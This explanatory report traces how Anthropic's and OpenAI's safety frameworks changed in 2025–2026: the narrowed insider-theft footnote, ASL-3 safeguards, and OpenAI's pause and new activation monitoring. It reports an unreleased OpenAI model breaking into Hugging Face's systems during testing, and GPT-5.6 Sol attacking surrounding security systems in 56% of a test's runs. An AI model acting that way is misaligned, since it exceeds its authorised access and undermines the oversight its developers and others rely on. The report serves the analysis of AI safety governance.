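Until May 2025, the footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so an insider had to fit both descriptions to fall outside the standard. On 14 May, Anthropic changed it to exclude any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. It defined a sophisticated insider more by access than by skill, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request further access to them.

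| Insider | Footnote in RSP 2.1 | Footnote in RSP 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no such access, acts alone | Covered | Covered |
| Has such access, acts alone | Covered | Excluded |
| Has no such access, works for a state | Covered | Excluded |
| Highly sophisticated, works for a state | Excluded | Excluded |

The third row is a smaller change than it seems. The main text of the policy already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, including by compromising an insider, so the old footnote was hard to reconcile with it. The real reduction is in the second row, where the policy no longer covers theft by employees who work closely with the weights and act for their own reasons.

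In October 2024, Anthropic had published non-binding plans for ASL-3 security that dealt with this group at some length. It intended to end persistent, high-privilege access to the weights, require more than one person's authorisation, and grant only temporary access with the fewest permissions necessary. It also planned to simulate insider attacks. After the change to the footnote, Anthropic no longer had to show that these measures would stop an employee with that kind of access, though the change does not mean that it abandoned them.

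### ASL-3 eight days later

On 22 May 2025, eight days after RSP 2.2 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 protections for the first time. It had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but it could not do so for Opus 4. Under its policy, that was enough to apply ASL-3, even though Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

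The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate models that monitor conversations and block help with weapons. Anthropic also reported more than 100 security controls. Some required a second person to approve access to the weights, and others limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because the weights are very large, this limit gives the company time to notice a theft.

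Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, welcomed the protections but accused Anthropic of quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so that it could clear it. He made several points against calling the change minor:

- Anthropic had not said how many employees could get access to systems that process the weights. If most technical staff could, the exclusion was a large one.
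- Outside criminals often work by taking over an employee's account. A company that is not secure against its own staff may therefore not be secure against those criminals either, and the standard still covers them.
- Employees can most easily judge their company's security by asking whether they could steal the weights themselves. If the standard no longer covers them, they lose a simple way of noticing that the company falls short.

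Anthropic explained that theft by such insiders contributes little to the dangers for which it requires ASL-3. Most of the risk from a model that helps novices make weapons comes from the many users who might get past its safeguards. For a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic was mainly concerned about the model's own behaviour, which tighter security would not change.

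Greenblatt replied that someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and that it could then spread to people who want weapons. He also pointed out that ASL-3 has to be good enough for every model up to the ASL-4 threshold, and that the most capable of those would be well worth stealing.

Anthropic's argument about novices is reasonable for a model like Claude Opus 4, but Greenblatt's argument is stronger for later models held to the same standard. The argument about novices was also just as true in October 2024 and March 2025, when Anthropic revised its policy and left the exclusion narrow. By May, however, the standard was about to apply. Anthropic may have found, while putting the controls in place, that the insider requirement would take much longer to meet than the rest. In that case, RSP 2.2 also reflected a lesson from use, though Anthropic did not give this reason.

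Anthropic could instead have delayed the release or used interim measures, which the policy allowed when the company could not meet ASL-3 immediately, provided that they reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Either choice would have shown outsiders that the company was not ready, whereas a narrower standard let it report that it had met ASL-3 in full. Anthropic did publish the change, with a marked-up text and a change log, but Greenblatt's complaint about the timing is still fair. A threshold is supposed to constrain a company most when a model reaches it. If the company can redefine the safeguard that week, outsiders learn little from its announcement that it has complied.

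Anthropic had a similar experience on 10 February 2026, when it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. The assessment depended on more subjective judgement than the company liked. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging work, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, it replaced the entire policy with RSP 3.0.

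### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Shortly before August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached a higher threshold, the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests.

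OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the finding therefore led OpenAI to pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and to slow Astra's development.

On 18 August, OpenAI said that as a result it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It now required a new monitoring system for all such training, and for tests in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, roughly every word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30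 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been running such monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

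In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together across training and deployment. Journalists who attended its briefing called this a rewrite and said most of the framework dated from 2023. That is roughly right for the cyber thresholds, but OpenAI had replaced much of the rest in April 2025.

It is hard to say which of the two events mattered more. Axios reports that OpenAI denied the new measures were simply a reaction to the breach and presented them as part of a general tightening as models improve. The events exposed different weaknesses. Astra was not the model involved in the breach, so OpenAI would have had to work out what the Critical level required even if the breach had not happened. The breach showed that a model can do damage during testing, before anyone has decided to release it, a risk that version 2 of the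 framework covers only briefly.

### The rewrite by December 2026

OpenAI released Astra without waiting for a new version of its framework. On 1 September, it confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release under the existing framework.

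Part of OpenAI's evidence came from a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The large training run had already restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, announced Astra's release, 27 days after the company first said it could not rule out the Critical level.

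OpenAI continued to apply its standards case by case. On 28 September, it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it was the first model OpenAI released to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz credited the company for admitting this, but did not expect its extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough if it mattered most. So by the end of the year, OpenAI was applying version 2 at the Critical level in one category and at High in the other two.

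The promised revision had not appeared by 5 December, 109 days after the announcement. OpenAI's *Safety* lists related posts from October and early November, including new rules for how its models should behave and a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from research through release, which is much of what the new framework was meant to cover.

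There was also some doubt about who would write it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The delay suggests that reaching a threshold does not by itself force a company to revise its framework by a particular date. OpenAI could release a Critical model under its old text because that text required only safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company decides what is sufficient. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard specified which thieves it had to stop, so Anthropic had to meet that requirement, delay the model or change the wording. An approaching threshold is more likely to produce a visible amendment when the rule is specific. If the rule is vaguer, the company can change its interpretation instead, and outsiders won't see that change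 in the text.
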